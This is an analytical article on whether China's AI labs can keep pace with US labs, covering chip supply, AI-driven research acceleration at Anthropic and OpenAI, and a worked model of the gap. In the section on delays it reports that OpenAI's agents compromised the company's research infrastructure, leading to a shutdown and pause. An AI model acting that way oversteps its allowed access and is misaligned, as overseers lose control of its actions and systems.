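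Some of the money is reaching memory makers. Shares in CXMT rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about 500 billion yuan. ByteDance then signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. The share price gain went to shareholders rather than to CXMT, but it makes it easier for the company to raise money for new factories. CXMT still makes very little high-bandwidth memory, so ByteDance may spend much of the $7 billion on ordinary memory.

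The chips are getting better as well as more numerous. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token as the older 910C, or roughly as much as Nvidia's GB300. Labs help by writing software for these chips. DeepSeek, for example, published its inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips.

However, spending more money increases advanced chip production only slowly. Chan says Chinese factories hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of the older type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype that uses extreme ultraviolet light, but Chan thinks its commercial use is probably years away. A lab can replace its best model in a few months, while a chip industry needs several years to turn today's orders into a better manufacturing process. Even with Huawei's faster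 roadmap, Epoch AI expects the company's chips to stay well behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### Do Chinese models speed up Chinese research?

The evidence for this cycle is the weakest. Engineers at Chinese labs surely use coding agents, but no Chinese lab seems to have published figures on how much of its research its models do, so outsiders can't tell how much the models speed up that research.

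Test scores suggest that Chinese models are less useful for this than US ones. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on a test of independent research, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent, and most open-weight models scored below 10. On a test of realistic software engineering, V4.1 Flash scored highest among open-weight models, at 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.

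The main obstacles are that Chinese agents are weaker than US ones and that labs need chips to run the experiments those agents propose. Researchers could use US agents through resellers, but then the cycle would depend on access that US companies are trying to end. Cost is a smaller obstacle. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day. If DeepSeek gave 300 researchers the same amount for 250 working days, it would cost about $45 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the 50 billion yuan it was raising.

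According to the commentary in 虎嗅, China still has to build a research cycle of its own. The commentary predicts that the best years of Chinese AI will start once the industry does this and stops looking up to foreign "teachers".

### Faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI

All four cycles also operate in the United States, where the research cycle appears to be running much faster. The best evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

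METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

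METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent figure. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If it increased this in proportion to the computing power for the final training run, AI would explain less than half of the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese lab with agents as good as Claude but no extra chips would get less than half of Anthropic's speed-up.

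Anthropic's figures show that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, 虎嗅 reports. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a news report, describes the same change. Research did not necessarily become a quarter faster, because Claude may have taken over the easiest tasks first, and the rest of a project can still have to wait for people.

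OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

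OpenAI followed this with a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November. According to 虎嗅, agent effort rose elevenfold, from 0.5 workdays per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October, and reached 8 in the pretraining and post-training teams. But in the four weeks to 18 October, each active experimenter ran only 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, and some of that increase came from OpenAI's larger supply of chips. The agents also remain unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help but failed three-quarters of complex inference programming tasks.

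### If both sides speed up

To see how these differences could affect the gap, suppose a US lab is eight months ahead of a Chinese lab. Until now both have improved at the same pace, because the Chinese lab made up for having fewer chips by learning from its rival. If a step is one month of progress at that pace, the US lab starts at step 8 and the Chinese lab at step 0.

Each lab's pace then rises by a factor of

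(growth in research labour)^0.55 × (growth in research compute)^0.45

which is the formula Tadepalli uses, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Agents multiply the US lab's research labour by 2.5, and it gets 1.5 times as much computing power for experiments. Its pace rises to 2.5^0.55 × 1.5^0.45, or about 2 steps a month, in line with METR's estimate. The Chinese lab has weaker agents, which multiply its labour by 1.5, and gets no more chips. Its pace rises to 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25 steps a month. The increases in labour and compute are invented, both paces stay constant from then on, and the example ignores growth in the compute used for final training runs.

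| Months from the start | US lab (steps) | Chinese lab (steps) | Gap in steps | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 24 | 56 | 30 | 26 | 13 |

The Chinese lab improves faster than ever before, yet the number of steps between it and the US lab more than triples in two years. The lag in months falls at first, because the Chinese lab is still taking steps that the US lab took at its old, slower pace. After six months, anyone who measured only the lag in months would think the Chinese lab was catching up.

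The result depends heavily on the US lab's pace. If the US lab advances 1.4 steps a month, METR's figure for all developers, the Chinese lab would roughly keep pace, with a lag of seven months after one year and a little over eight after two. If the US lab does reach 2 steps a month, the Chinese lab could match that pace with 2.8 times as much computing power for research, or with agents that multiply its labour by 3.5 instead of 1.5. More of either would start to close the gap.

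The example may also overstate how well the Chinese lab would do, since better models could keep speeding up the research that produces the next ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) warns that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra also points out that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. The leading lab runs into this problem first, which helps the lab behind it. Accounting for this rising difficulty and the role of training compute, Cotra estimates that agents may already have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress.

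### Can a follower keep up by learning?

The example assumes that the Chinese lab learns no more from its rival as the gap grows, but in practice a wider gap gives it more to learn. Suppose each step the gap grows beyond the original eight adds 0.1 steps a month to the Chinese lab's pace. At a gap of 15.5 steps, it would also move at 2 steps a month, and the gap would stop growing. A US lab moving at that pace covers 15.5 steps in just under eight months, so the lag in months would be about the same as at the start. The Chinese lab would keep pace without having agents or chips as good as its rival's, but it would never catch up.

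Whether this works depends on how much US labs reveal. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could learn from how it works. Labs also withhold strong models for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its pace had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that its unreleased models make the acceleration hard to deny. Chinese labs can learn little from such models until the models go on sale.

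### Delays at US labs

US labs sometimes slow themselves down for safety. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it further restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

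These measures delayed particular models much more than they reduced OpenAI's overall research. In the week after 7 August, the reinforcement learning teams gave Astra-class models 59 per cent less computing power, but they made up about 85 per cent of the difference by moving chips to other models. OpenAI expects the same to happen whenever new controls apply to only some of its work.

In the worked example, even a complete two-week halt to the US lab's research would shorten the lag by two weeks at most, and the lag would grow back in a little over five weeks. To close the original eight-step gap, the Chinese lab would need the US lab to stop research for more than six months. It would probably take longer, because the US lab would produce nothing new for it to learn from during the halt. Delaying a release while research continues helps even less, because it doesn't slow the US lab's progress.

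### Does the frontier matter most?

Chan argues that the Chinese government cares less about having the best model than about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. Luong argues that US controls on training chips do little to stop Chinese manufacturers from using open models and collecting data from them. Chinese companies can also build the machines that these models control. Unitree, a robot maker, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

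Customers often do not pay for the best model available, which gives this argument some support. Among US companies that use the payment service Ramp, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 8 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, while the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent, according to figures Willison quotes. A model eight months behind the frontier is probably good enough for answering customers' questions or checking invoices, so China could get much of the economic benefit of AI while its labs stayed behind.

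China does not lead in every use of AI, though. Chan notes that many people regard Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving cars. Adoption also does little to shorten the lag unless it brings in revenue or useful data. The argument is least convincing for AI research itself, because a lab with weaker agents makes slower progress on every later model.
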